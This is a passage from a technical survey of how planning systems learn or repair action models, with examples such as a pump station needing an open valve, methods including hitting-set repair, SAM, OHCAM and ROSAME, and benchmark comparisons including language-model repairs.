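Weber and Bryce ran Goalie with robust plans from the version of DeFault that counts single diagnoses, and with optimistic plans that ignore the uncertain entries. With robust plans, Goalie tended to fail and replan less often, and it took fewer actions on problems that needed around 100 steps. In runs of less than ten seconds, neither kind of plan was consistently faster in total time. In longer runs, optimistic planning could be up to ten times faster, although robust plans were faster on several hard problems. The better choice therefore depends on how much harm a failed action does. In a simulator it does almost none, so planning quickly and learning from mistakes can work better. At a pump station where a failed start may ruin the motor, extra minutes of planning are worth spending.

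Asking an expert can prevent the failed attempt. Weber extended Goalie to ask questions based on how its current plan could fail. For the plan [start-pump], it would ask whether the pump needs an open valve and ignore uncertain entries in actions it doesn't plan to use. With this approach, Goalie asked fewer questions and succeeded more often than when it asked many questions indiscriminately. It also succeeded more often than with trial and error.

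Earlier programs ran experiments to find conditions that nobody had marked as uncertain. Gil's EXPO compares a failed run with earlier successful runs of the same action. Facts that held in the successes but not in the failure become candidates for the missing precondition, and EXPO plans experiments to test them. For the grinding machine that left a rough surface, the comparison would identify the cutting fluid as a candidate if the model has a fact for it. In *Learning by Observation and Practice*, Wang (1995) describes a program that drafts action descriptions by watching an expert solve problems and refines them as it practises. Both methods deliberately run actions with uncertain outcomes, so they need a setting where a bad outcome is acceptable.

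### Repairing a model from plans that should work

Model repair starts from a complete but faulty domain file and changes it to fit the evidence. In *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025) distinguish it from learning a model from scratch. They group repair methods by what the repaired model must do, such as make an unsolvable problem solvable, accept given plans or reject given plans, and discuss how to choose among the models that meet the requirement. Methods that only make problems solvable do not add missing preconditions.

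Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher define an atomic repair as adding or removing one entry in an action's lists of positive preconditions, negative preconditions, add effects or delete effects. The pump station has three actions and four facts, so with four lists per action there are 48 possible entries, each either present or absent. An atomic repair changes one of them, so there are 2⁴⁸ possible sets of repairs, or about 281 trillion. A solution is a set that satisfies all the positive and negative test plans.

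In *Planning Domain Repair as a Diagnosis Problem*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2022) treated a model's rejection of a plan that should work like a machine fault that several broken parts could explain. Their 2023 repair program derives a set of edits from each failed test, at least one of which must be part of the repair. It then finds the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest collection of edits that includes at least one from every set, applies those edits and runs the tests again. If an edit causes a new failure, the program adds the new requirement and repeats the search until every test passes.

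The smallest repair may be the wrong one. Suppose a pump model correctly requires valve-open for start-pump but omits valve-open from the effects of open-valve. It then rejects the working plan [open-valve, start-pump] at the second step. Either of two single edits would make the model accept the plan. One adds the missing effect to open-valve. The other removes valve-open from the preconditions of start-pump, which leaves the model even more permissive than M.

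More generally, a plan that should work never gives a reason to add a precondition, because an extra precondition cannot help any plan to run. In *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot look for a minimal repair from an example problem and plan. Their repairs can only remove conditions, remove effects or add effects, so they cannot restore the missing precondition of start-pump.

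### Counter-example plans at the pump station

A counter-example plan is valid in the flawed model but fails in the real one. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) extends the hitting-set method to use such plans together with plans that should work. An operator who has watched [start-pump] fail can enter it as a counter-example plan that must fail at step one.

The pump station's initial state is empty, so a repair that makes start-pump inapplicable there must add a precondition that is false in that state. All four facts are false there, so one failure leaves four possible single-edit repairs. Suppose the operator also knows that [open-valve, close-guard, start-pump] works. Just before start-pump runs in that plan, valve-open and guard-closed are true, and pump-on and flow are false. The table shows how the four candidates perform on the original failure, this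 successful plan, and a third test in which the operator closes the guard but leaves the valve shut, and the start fails.

| New precondition of start-pump | Rejects [start-pump] | Accepts [open-valve, close-guard, start-pump] | Rejects [close-guard, start-pump] at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| valve-open | yes | yes | yes |
| guard-closed | yes | yes | no |
| pump-on | yes | no | yes |
| flow | yes | no | yes |

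After the first two tests, valve-open and guard-closed both remain as possible repairs. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher note that the hitting-set program chooses arbitrarily among repairs of the same size, so it may choose guard-closed. The planner can then return [close-guard, start-pump], which fails because the valve is still shut. Entering that failure as another negative plan leaves only valve-open. The operator could have avoided the second failure by using [open-valve, start-pump] as the positive plan, because it works with the guard open and so rules out guard-closed.

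A cautious engineer might add both preconditions after the first two tests. This repair is larger than the smallest one and adds an unnecessary step to some plans, but it prevents the second failed start. The smallest repair is a sensible guess if most of the model is right, but choosing a repair by size alone ignores how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

A finite list of plans also can't cover every case. The operator can forbid [start-pump] and [close-guard, start-pump], but infinitely many longer plans start the pump with the valve shut. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher instead let the modeller write requirements in a temporal logic, which describes how facts may change over time. A single rule that the pump must never start while the valve is shut covers all these plans. But somebody has to know about the valve to write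 that rule, whereas a failed plan can reveal the problem to someone who doesn't.

### How hard it is to find the smallest repair

A proposed repair is easy to check by applying its edits and running every test plan. Finding the smallest repair is hard in the worst case, even when all the failures involve a single action. Suppose the model lists no preconditions for an action, but the action has failed in several different states. Suppose it has also succeeded once in a state where every fact was true, so it cannot require any fact to be false. Each failure then means that the action requires at least one of the facts that were false at the time. The smallest repair is the smallest set of preconditions that includes at least one such fact for each failure, known as a minimum hitting set.

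Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher (2021) studied how hard it is to make a given plan valid by changing the model. They found that most versions of this problem are NP-complete, although some are easy.

Repair can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. The 2023 program found a smallest repair within a second for all but one of the flawed domains in its benchmark. The more serious limit is that a repaired model can agree with every known success and failure while most of its errors remain. In later experiments, Lin and colleagues randomly added and removed preconditions and effects in standard planning domains, then tried to recover the originals. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher report the results on 12 of these domains. The program's repairs pass every test by design, but on average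 they contained only 41% of the true corrections, and 69% of the proposed edits were correct.

### Using names to choose a repair

The hitting-set program does not use the names of actions and facts. To a person, "start-pump requires valve-open" sounds more plausible than "start-pump requires flow". Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested whether language models could use such clues, giving 15 of them the 12 damaged domains and asking for a list of edits. One prompt contained only the domain file, and the other also contained the positive and negative test plans.

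The table compares the hitting-set program with the two strongest language models, both at high reasoning effort. Precision is the share of proposed edits that are correct, recall is the share of true corrections found, and F₁ is their harmonic mean. All figures are averages over the domains.

| Method | Test plans in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F₁ | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
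| Hitting sets | – | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2 | no | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2 | yes | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yes | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 92% |

GLM 5.2 found about twice as many of the true corrections as the hitting-set program, without being given any test plans. But its repairs were not guaranteed to pass the tests. In the Thoughtful domain, its repair passed only 6% of them, as did DeepSeek's, even when the prompt contained the tests. Including the test plans did not always help, because long lists sometimes exceeded a model's input limit or led to unusable answers. Smaller models did much worse. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored an F₁ of 0.04 without the test plans.

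The domains are public, so the language models may have reproduced the correct versions from their training data. Each result comes from a single run per domain. The researchers left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading. That is reasonable for a test of whether models can use names, but a real domain file may also contain unhelpful names. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend using a language model to rank the candidate repairs and a symbolic program to ensure that the chosen repair passes every test. They have not yet built and tested this combination.

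### Acting before the repair is certain

A system can keep several possible repairs instead of choosing one at once. In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) consider repairs written in a small, fixed language of rules, keep every one that fits the observations, and give each a weight. They tested this on 24 simulated two-stage devices. Each stage accepts or rejects a combination of four on/off settings according to a hidden rule. The controller starts with a wrong rule and six observations for each stage. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proposed a repaired rule for each of the 48 stages. All its proposals fitted the observations, but only 16 were exactly right.

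For each task, the controller can try a route, which consists of one setting for each stage, or use a backup that always works and costs 8. If the settings cost *c*_A and *c*_B, and the weighted repairs predict acceptance with probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B, the expected cost of trying the route first is

*c*_A + *p*_A*c*_B + 8(1 − *p*_A*p*_B)

The controller pays for the second stage only if the first accepts, and pays for the backup if either rejects.

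The controller can also run a test before choosing a route. In one recorded decision, the backup had the lowest expected cost, at 8. The repairs gave a 0.278 chance that the second stage would accept a certain setting, which would reduce the expected cost to 3.41. Testing that setting was therefore worth 0.278 × (8 − 3.41), or about 1.28, which exceeded the test's cost of 1. The controller ran the test, the stage accepted the setting, and the route succeeded at a cost of 3.25. The test would have been worth nothing if it could not have changed the choice of route, however much it revealed about the rule.

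Without tests, relying entirely on the language model's repair led to a total cost of 9,227 over 1,536 separate tasks. Giving that repair half the weight and sharing the rest equally among all compatible repairs reduced the total by about 2%, to 9,030. Costs were lower on eight devices, higher on nine and unchanged on seven.

The pattern changed when each device did 64 jobs in a row and the controller learned from every attempt:

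| Starting weights | Tests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half on the language model's repair | none | 8,500 |
| Half on the language model's repair | up to four per device, chosen to reduce the cost of later jobs | 8,069 |
| Equal | none | 7,960 |
| Equal | up to four per device, chosen for information | 7,921 |

Equal weights without tests beat the language model's guess with tests, though the gap of 110 could be chance. The gap of 541 between the two rows without tests is more reliable. Trusting the language model's repair seems to have kept the controller from finding the repair's mistakes. The controller used the backup on 741 jobs, against 571 with equal weights, and using the backup gives no evidence about the rules. During ordinary work, it disproved 16 of the 32 wrong repairs when it favoured them and 30 when it did not. An overly restrictive repair can persist because the controller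 avoids the action that would show it to be wrong.

In these experiments, a rejected setting added only its own price to the total, and the backup always completed the task. Both assumptions favour trying an action and learning from the result. If a failed attempt could destroy the device, the expected cost would have to include a much larger penalty for failure, and the controller would have more reason to run a test first or use the backup.

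## How learning from past executions loses preconditions

Model repair starts from an existing domain file. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues) describes model learning as the extreme case of repair, in which the initial model is empty. A learning program usually receives a set of traces and the names of the actions and facts, and must infer each action's preconditions and effects. An engineer with no time to model the pump station could give such a program the station's logs. The learned model may well predict the effects of start-pump correctly but omit the precondition that the valve is open.

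### What successful runs leave open

Suppose the log contains 500 successful starts, all with the valve open and the guard closed. Pump-on and flow change from false to true in every start, so the program can list both as add effects. A single run is enough for that if the log is accurate. Valve-open and guard-closed are true before and after each start.

A prevail condition is a precondition that the action does not change. Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* that a fact that is true before every execution and stays true could equally be a prevail condition or irrelevant to the action. At the pump station, four lists of positive preconditions fit the log: valve-open alone, guard-closed alone, both, or neither. With *k* such facts, 2ᵏ lists fit.

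A successful start with the guard open would rule out the two lists that contain guard-closed, but no successful start can rule out the empty list, because an action without preconditions can succeed in any state. Ruling out the empty list takes a failed start with the valve shut, and operators who know the station don't try to start with it shut.

Preconditions that an action deletes are easier to find. Picking up a block requires the block to be on the table and then makes that fact false, so the program can infer the precondition from the change. An action leaves prevail conditions such as valve-open unchanged, so whether the program learns them depends on how it chooses among models that fit the traces equally well.

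### Thresholds and noise

ARMS, which Yang, Wu and Jiang published in 2007, was for years the standard program for this task. It treats learning as a weighted MAX-SAT problem, in which a solver decides which statements, such as "valve-open is a precondition of start-pump", are true so as to maximize the total weight of the constraints satisfied. ARMS bases the weight on how often the fact and the action occur together in the traces, and a pair has to pass a threshold to count as a likely precondition. If the threshold is 50% and the logger recorded the valve's position in only 30% of the starts, the pair falls below the threshold even though the valve was open every time.

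ARMS also assumes that the recorded actions and states are correct, as *Learning Action Models from Disordered and Noisy Plan Traces* (2019) notes. Its successor for noisy traces, AMAN (2013), allows for logs that record the wrong action. AMAN builds candidate models from the traces and uses a probabilistic model to relate the observed action to the correct one, according to *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018).

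Noise can remove a precondition even when it affects few records. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) presents DIAS, a neural network that learns from the states before and after each action. Reiter and colleagues tested it with randomly flipped facts in the training states. In two transport and repair domains, Logistics and Spanner, an average of one flipped fact per transition was enough to make all five learned models too permissive. Each allowed every transition that the real model allows, but also some that the real model forbids. Reiter and colleagues think that training dropped preconditions which the noise seemed to violate in a few percent of an action's executions. In three other domains, by contrast, models trained with up to four flips per transition were at worst too restrictive.

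### Learning from the order of actions

LOCM, which Cresswell, McCluskey and West introduced in 2009, learns from action sequences without state observations. One sequence might be a truck driving from A to B and then from B to C. LOCM treats each object as moving through a small set of states, and assumes that an object's next action requires the state in which the previous action left it. It can infer from the truck's journeys that a truck must be at B to leave B.

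A system that learns from the order of actions in past executions can't infer that driving from A to B requires a road. No action changes the road, and its presence can't be detected from the order of the truck's actions. Facts that appear in the initial state and in preconditions but never in effects are called static. Without them, the learned model allows the truck to drive straight from A to C even if no road connects the two, and a planner that minimises cost will take that shortcut.

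Gregory and Cresswell addressed this problem in 2015 with LOP, an extension of LOCM that requires optimal plans as input. If the learned model allows a shorter plan than the recorded one, the model must be missing some static condition. Sharma and colleagues use the same reasoning in their method for the hot 3D-printed object.

Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, write that the scope of the LOCM programs is unclear. They describe a 2024 successor, SIFT, as sound, complete and scalable. SIFT also learns from actions alone, but the log must name every object an action involves.

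### A preference for short lists

Many learning methods prefer the simplest model that fits the data. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, build this preference into a program called OHCAM. It gives each hypothesis *h* the score

*L*(*h*) = |*C*| log α + (FP + FN) log ε

Here |*C*| is the number of conditions in the hypothesis, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives it produces on the recorded executions. α and ε are between 0 and 1, so every extra condition and every wrong prediction lowers the score.

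A condition therefore enters the model only if it removes more than log α / log ε errors. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that ratio is 2, so valve-open has to account for at least three failed starts. In the log of 500 successful starts, the empty list makes no wrong predictions and incurs no penalty, so the learner chooses it. The preference for simpler models also kept random flips from producing effects that don't exist in tests with 10% noise. OHCAM can tolerate this preference because it also collects failures of its own.

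### A preference for long lists

ROSAME, a neural learner from 2024, has the opposite preference. Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, describe its training loss as a sum of three terms:

loss = *L*_pred + *L*_app + λ*L*_bias

*L*_pred penalises wrong predictions of the next state, and *L*_app penalises preconditions that were false when the action ran. *L*_bias penalises every fact that is not a precondition in the model. Without *L*_bias, the loss would be the same whether or not start-pump required valve-open.

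A short calculation shows how strong the bias is. Take one fact that the action never changes, let *q* be the learned probability that it is a precondition, and let *f* be the share of executions in which it was false beforehand. If the program recognises the states correctly, the terms that depend on *q* are *f q*² + λ(1 − *q*)², and they are smallest at

*q* = λ / (λ + *f*)

Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.4. Valve-open was never false, so *q* rises to 1 and the precondition stays. A guard that was open in half of the starts gets a *q* of 0.44. A fact that was false in a tenth of the executions gets a *q* of 0.8, so the model would probably list it as a precondition even though the action worked without it. This tolerance is useful when the states come from unreliable images, but otherwise it causes restrictive errors.

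DIAS has a similar term that favours preconditions, and Reiter and colleagues tested the method with and without it. The full method produced a model with exactly the same transitions as the real one in 56 of 70 runs, compared with only 12 of 70 without the term. In 64 of the 70 runs without the term, the model still allowed every real transition, so at least 52 of those models were wrong only because they also allowed transitions that the real one doesn't.

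The longer lists can rule out actions that are possible. Across 47 action schemas, DIAS listed an average of 915 negative preconditions on changeable facts per run, compared with 8 in the original models, and 1,264 static ones, compared with 79. Most were harmless because they always hold when the action is possible. In one Logistics run, however, the learned action for unloading a package required the city to have a location besides its airport. The single training problem always had one, so nothing contradicted the extra condition.

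### Learning from images

In the 2026 work by Xi and colleagues, the program isn't given the actions either. It receives a symbolic description of the first and last states and images of the states in between. From these it has to predict the states, the actions and the model together, and an error in one prediction can reinforce errors in the others. After an initial phase, a solver therefore takes three or four traces in each round of training and finds the states, actions and preconditions that are closest to the predictions and obey the planning rules exactly. These then become training targets. In all six test settings, which covered five domains, the learned preconditions and effects exactly matched the reference model. The traces were random walks from random starting states, so irrelevant facts were probably false often enough for the program to reject them. If operators always close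 the guard, their log contains no actions taken with it open, so the program would lack this kind of evidence about whether a closed guard is a precondition.

The images in those tests showed the whole state. Kikaj and colleagues covered parts of the images, either at random or around the objects involved in the action, and compared their own program, NeSyAM, with ROSAME-I, the version of ROSAME that learns from images and known actions. Their domains have 191 pairs of an action and a fact. The fact is a precondition or an effect of the action in 90 pairs and is not involved in the other 101. The table shows how many pairs of each kind the programs labelled correctly, averaged over three runs. The second figure in each cell is the published number of correct labels for all 191 pairs minus the first figure.

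| Images | NeSyAM: involved / uninvolved | ROSAME-I: involved / uninvolved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.0 / 28.3 | 87.0 / 96.3 |
| Covered at random | 88.3 / 36.3 | 61.3 / 46.3 |
| Covered around the action | 89.3 / 24.3 | 68.0 / 59.0 |

ROSAME-I loses about a quarter or more of the relevant preconditions and effects, counted together, when the images don't show the whole state. It predicts each state from that moment's image alone, then compares neighbouring states. If a robot's gripper is out of view, a wrong prediction about what it holds directly affects the learned action. NeSyAM simulates sequences of states from the first image and compares them with all the later images and the final state, so later evidence can correct an earlier prediction.

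NeSyAM has no term that prefers either reading of a fact that the action doesn't change. It found nearly all the real entries but also gave most of the uninvolved facts a role. Kikaj and colleagues suggest either adding a preference for leaving facts out or using traces in which the uninvolved facts are sometimes false. With the first remedy, the learner could again drop the valve-open precondition, since a model without it fits the successful starts just as well.

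### Conditions that the learner cannot express

A program may also be unable to represent a necessary precondition, however good the traces are. Jansen and colleagues give the example of moving a package between two trucks parked at the same place. The action changes which truck holds the package but doesn't change anything about the place. If the log omits the place, a program that identifies an action's objects from the facts that change will never include it, so the learned action could move a package between trucks in different cities.

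L1, a 2024 program that learns from states and action names, can't express some preconditions. Reiter and colleagues asked its developers to run it on 13 domains. It learned six perfectly but missed preconditions of this kind in the other seven. In four of those seven, L1 couldn't express the precondition because it involved an object that doesn't appear in any effect.

Jansen and colleagues' own program, SYNTH, looks for a description that picks out each object the log doesn't mention. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the log might record a move only as "up". SYNTH can represent this action with preconditions that identify the blank cell, the cell below it and the tile in that cell. Each description fits only one object in any state. They prove that the method is correct and complete for domains where such descriptions exist and every action changes the state.

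### Older and current learners

*Passive Algorithms*, in the documentation for the public benchmark AMLGym, shows what kind of traces each current program needs. These programs and SIFT have largely replaced the older ones.

| What the traces record | Earlier programs | Current programs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct states | – | SAM (2021) |
| Incomplete states | ARMS (2007), FAMA (2019) | OffLAM (2025) |
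| Noisy states | AMAN (2013) | NOLAM (2024), ROSAME (2024) |
| Actions only | LOCM (2009) | SIFT (2024) |

*Learning action models with minimal observability*, by Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia, presents FAMA, which turns the learning task into a planning problem. The paper tests FAMA against ARMS. Unlike the others, SAM guarantees that its models approve only plans that work, under assumptions discussed in the next section.

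### How researchers score a learned model

The oldest kind of score compares the text of the learned model with a reference model. *Learning Action Models from Disordered and Noisy Plan Traces* adds up the missing and superfluous preconditions and divides by the number of possible ones. At the pump station, start-pump has four possible positive preconditions. A model that omits valve-open and a model that includes it but wrongly adds guard-closed both have an error rate of 1/4. The first model leads to a plan that fails because the pump won't start, while the second adds one unnecessary step. Syntactic precision and recall at least separate the two errors.

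Stern and colleagues argue that a learned model should also face tests that don't need a reference model, only an environment in which to try actions:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Predicted applicability | whether the model allows an action in the states where it really works |
| Predicted effects | whether the model predicts the right changes when the action does work |
| Solving ratio | the share of test problems for which the planner finds a plan that reaches the goal in the environment |
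| False-plan ratio | the share of test problems for which the planner finds a plan that fails there |

The false-plan ratio is the most direct measure of permissive errors, but researchers have seldom reported it. Stern and colleagues list the original evaluations of nine learning programs, and only two, those of OffLAM and NOLAM, include the ratio.

### Good scores and failing plans

To compare the measures, Stern and colleagues ran SAM, OffLAM, NOLAM and ROSAME on 20 domains from planning competitions. Each program learned from ten traces, in which a simulated agent followed a correct plan but took a random action about one time in five. The researchers tested predictions on states from another 100 traces, and tested plans on up to ten new problems per domain.

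OffLAM solved every test problem in 18 of the 20 domains. In the other two, every plan failed, although its models scored high on most other measures. The table includes SAM's results for comparison and one case from ROSAME.

| Domain and learner | Syntactic precision / recall | Applicability precision / recall | Problems solved | Problems with a failing plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack, OffLAM | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
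| Childsnack, SAM | 0.63 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 100% | 0% |
| Goldminer, OffLAM | 0.80 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Goldminer, SAM | 0.39 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 100% | 0% |
| Barman, ROSAME | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 4% | 38% |

In Childsnack, the planner has to make sandwiches and take them to children on trays. In the original domain, a sandwich can be put on a tray only if the tray is in the kitchen. The domain file refers to the kitchen as a constant, a fixed object that is not one of the action's parameters. OffLAM doesn't support constants, so it couldn't learn this precondition. The rest of the action looks correct, but a planner can now load a tray in another room and skip the trip back to the kitchen. SAM does support constants. Its model contains many superfluous preconditions, which explains its low syntactic precision, but planners could still solve the problems with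 it.

Goldminer shows that testing predictions is not enough either. On the test states, OffLAM's model had perfect scores, to two decimal places, for predicting both applicability and effects. But it lacked a delete effect that never occurred in the training traces, and the test traces came from the same kind of simulated agent. The planner then relied on a fact that the missing effect should have deleted. Stern and colleagues explain that when a model's errors make goals easier to reach, planners can exploit them by steering towards states that the model describes wrongly. A high average score over ordinary states is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate in the states a plan will visit. SAM and NOLAM avoided these failures by treating the unseen effect as a negative precondition.

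For the bartending domain Barman, ROSAME's models led to a plan for 42% of the problems on average, and about nine in ten of those plans failed. ROSAME is designed for noisy data, which this benchmark doesn't contain, and Stern and colleagues didn't tune its settings. Each domain has at most ten problems, so the contrast between columns matters more than the exact percentages.

### Choosing which actions to try

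A program that acts for itself can collect the failures that ordinary logs lack. OHCAM keeps several hypotheses about each action, weights them by how well they fit the data, and looks for actions on whose outcome they disagree. It measures the disagreement as entropy. If the hypotheses give a probability *p* that an action will work, the uncertainty about whether it works is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

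and OHCAM adds the uncertainty about the effects, multiplied by *p*, because it sees them only if the action works. Suppose it gives equal weight to a model in which start-pump needs the valve open and one in which it doesn't. If they agree on everything else, starting the pump with the valve open yields no information, since both predict success. Starting it with the valve shut yields 1 bit. Once OHCAM is 90% sure of the precondition, the same attempt is worth only 0.47 bits. It also simulates several steps ahead, because the most informative state may take some preparation to reach.

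Jewett and colleagues tested OHCAM on six domains in which an action's effects can depend on the situation. OHCAM chose its own 100 actions, while two rival programs learned from traces of an expert planner that already had the correct model. The table shows the average percentage of test problems solved without a failed action.

| Domain | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM | Cluster&Intersect |
|---|---|---|---|
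| Satellite | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| Maintenance | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| Briefcase | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Miconic | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| CityCar | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Nurikabe | 96 | 0 | 10 |

These percentages don't separate problems with a failing plan from those with no plan. Jewett and colleagues attribute Conditional-SAM's losses in the larger domains to overly restrictive conditions, which need more data to remove. OHCAM's choice of actions mattered as well as its learning method, since the rival programs solved more problems when they learned from the actions OHCAM chose than from random ones. On a real robot arm, where about 5% of observations or movements went wrong, OHCAM learned from 250 actions and solved all 15 test tasks, including one to clean a plate without knocking over a can that stood on it.

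*Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to actions that involve quantities. AMLGym now includes programs that choose their own actions as well as programs that learn from fixed traces.

OHCAM scores a possible experiment only by the information it is expected to yield, with no penalty for failure. Like Gil's experiments, it therefore suits settings where a failed attempt does little harm, and is unsuitable for an experiment that starts the pump against a shut valve.

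## Learning models that approve only executable plans

If a failed attempt could destroy the machine, a learner has to rely on records of actions that worked. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, give the example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body and probably can't make a new plan when one fails. A learner can't tell from successful runs alone which of the conditions that held every time an action was taken are real preconditions. Stern and Juba therefore treat all of them as preconditions, which is the basis of safe action model learning (SAM).

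### The algorithm

SAM takes traces in which every action succeeded and every state is complete and correct. It works with literals, so each fact counts twice, once as true and once as false. For each action *a* that appears in the traces, SAM does the following:

1. It starts with every literal as a precondition of *a*, and with no effects.
2. For each recorded execution of *a*, with state *s* before and *s*′ after, it removes every precondition that was false in *s*.
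3. From the same execution, it adds as an effect every literal that is true in *s*′ and was false in *s*.

The result does not depend on the order of the executions. If each state is the set of its true literals, the finished lists are

pre(*a*) = ⋂ *s* and eff(*a*) = ⋃ (*s*′ \ *s*)

taken over all recorded executions of *a*. Actions that never appear in the traces stay out of the model.

### Two starts at the pump station

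Suppose the pump station's log has a fifth fact, daylight, which has nothing to do with the pump. The log contains two traces, the first recorded by day and the second at night. In both, an operator opens the valve, closes the guard and starts the pump. The table shows what SAM learns about start-pump.

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | all ten literals, so the action is never applicable | none |
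| Trace 1 (day) | valve open, guard closed, daylight, pump off, no flow | pump-on, flow |
| Trace 2 (night) | valve open, guard closed, pump off, no flow | pump-on, flow |

The night start succeeded without daylight, so SAM drops daylight as a precondition. It keeps valve-open and guard-closed because both were true in every successful start. Only valve-open is a real precondition, but a learner that minimizes the number of preconditions would drop both on the same evidence. SAM would drop guard-closed too if the log contained a single successful start with the guard open.

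The learned model also gives the other two actions requirements they don't need. The operator always opened the valve before closing the guard, so in the learned model open-valve requires an open guard. If the guard is already closed and the valve is shut, the learned model allows no action, even though [open-valve, start-pump] would work in the real model.

### Why the learned model is safe

Stern and Juba prove that SAM outputs a safe action model, so every plan valid in that model also works in M\*.

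- **The action is applicable.** A real precondition was true before every successful execution, so SAM never removes it. The learned list therefore contains all the real preconditions, and any state that satisfies the learned list satisfies the real one.
- **The result is the same.** SAM lists only changes that the action really made, so it invents no effects. It may miss a real effect if the literal was already true before every recorded execution. But in that case SAM has kept the literal as a precondition, so it is true whenever the model allows the action, and the missing effect changes nothing.

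Suppose the pump's pressure would push a shut valve open. Neither trace shows this effect, because the valve was already open both times. The learned model omits the effect, but it requires the valve to be open before the pump runs, so its prediction is still correct. SAM avoided the failing plans in Goldminer in the same way.

### What the caution costs

The learned model may yield no plan for a problem that has one. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) extended SAM from concrete actions to action schemas and proved that no other safe model consistent with the same traces allows more than SAM's. This is because every precondition left in SAM's model could be real. For example, a second pump station might have an interlock that stops the pump from starting while the guard is open, and its log of successful starts could be identical to the first station's.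 Only more data or outside knowledge can loosen the model without giving up the safety guarantee.

The number of traces needed depends on how often the model may fail to find a plan. The analysis assumes that past and future problems come from the same source, and that each trace records a plan for one randomly drawn problem. For action schemas, Juba and colleagues show that this many traces are enough:

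*m* ≥ (1/ε) (2*N* ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | number of traces |
| ε | largest acceptable share of solvable problems for which the learned model has no plan |
| δ | acceptable probability that the traces are too unrepresentative to meet that target |
| *N* | number of ways to fill the slots of each kind of fact with an action's parameters, added up over all actions |

There are 3²ᴺ possible models. The exponent includes a 2 because each action has a list of preconditions and a list of effects, and the base is 3 because each entry can be positive, negative or absent. A model that would block more than a share ε of the recorded plans survives *m* random traces with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The bound makes *m* large enough that the probability of any such model surviving is at most δ.

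The pump station has three actions and five facts without parameters, so *N* is 15. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is 720 traces. Juba and colleagues calculate 324 traces for a small delivery domain with three action schemas.

The number of objects doesn't appear in the formula. LOAD-TRUCK has the same three parameters whether a company owns two trucks or 200, and loading any truck is evidence about all of them. Stern and Juba's earlier version learned each concrete action separately and needed

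*m* ≥ (2|*A*| ln *d* / ε) (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*|/δ))

traces, where |*A*| is the number of concrete actions, |*X*| the number of state variables and *d* the largest number of values a variable can take. The competition domain Transport has only three action schemas, but the largest problem used by Juba and colleagues has up to 3,600 concrete actions and 870 facts. At 5% for both ε and δ, the older formula gives about 89 million traces. The newer one gives at most about 16,500, even if every kind of fact could take any of an action's parameters.

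Even a small ε can make "no plan found" an unreliable answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 problems are solvable and the learned model misses 5% of those (ε = 0.05). The planner then finds no plan for 145 problems, 45 of which are solvable, so almost a third of its "no plan found" answers are wrong. Stern and Juba give the general formula for this fraction as εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ), where μ is the share of solvable problems.

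### One or two traces in 12 domains

In experiments, SAM needed far less data than the bounds suggest. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 domains from planning competitions. They generated problems, solved them using the correct model, and gave SAM the resulting steps one at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the correct one. SAM needed one trace in 11 domains and two in Parking, in which cars must be rearranged along kerbs. FAMA, which offers no safety guarantee, also recovered every model but needed up to four traces. The table shows the largest problem in five of the domains.

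| Domain | SAM: traces / steps | FAMA: traces / steps |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 14 blocks | 1 / 42 | 2 / 72 |
| Floortile, 5 × 4 tiles | 1 / 16 | 2 / 52 |
| Hanoi, 6 disks | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| Parking, 14 cars | 2 / 72 | 3 / 98 |
| Transport, 30 locations | 1 / 24 | 1 / 30 |

The bounds are so much higher because they must hold for any source of problems, including one that rarely produces the relevant situations. The competition problems are much more varied than a routine job. A single plan for stacking 14 blocks picks up blocks in many different situations, which quickly removes irrelevant conditions. By contrast, an operator who always closes the guard could add thousands of traces without removing the condition guard-closed.

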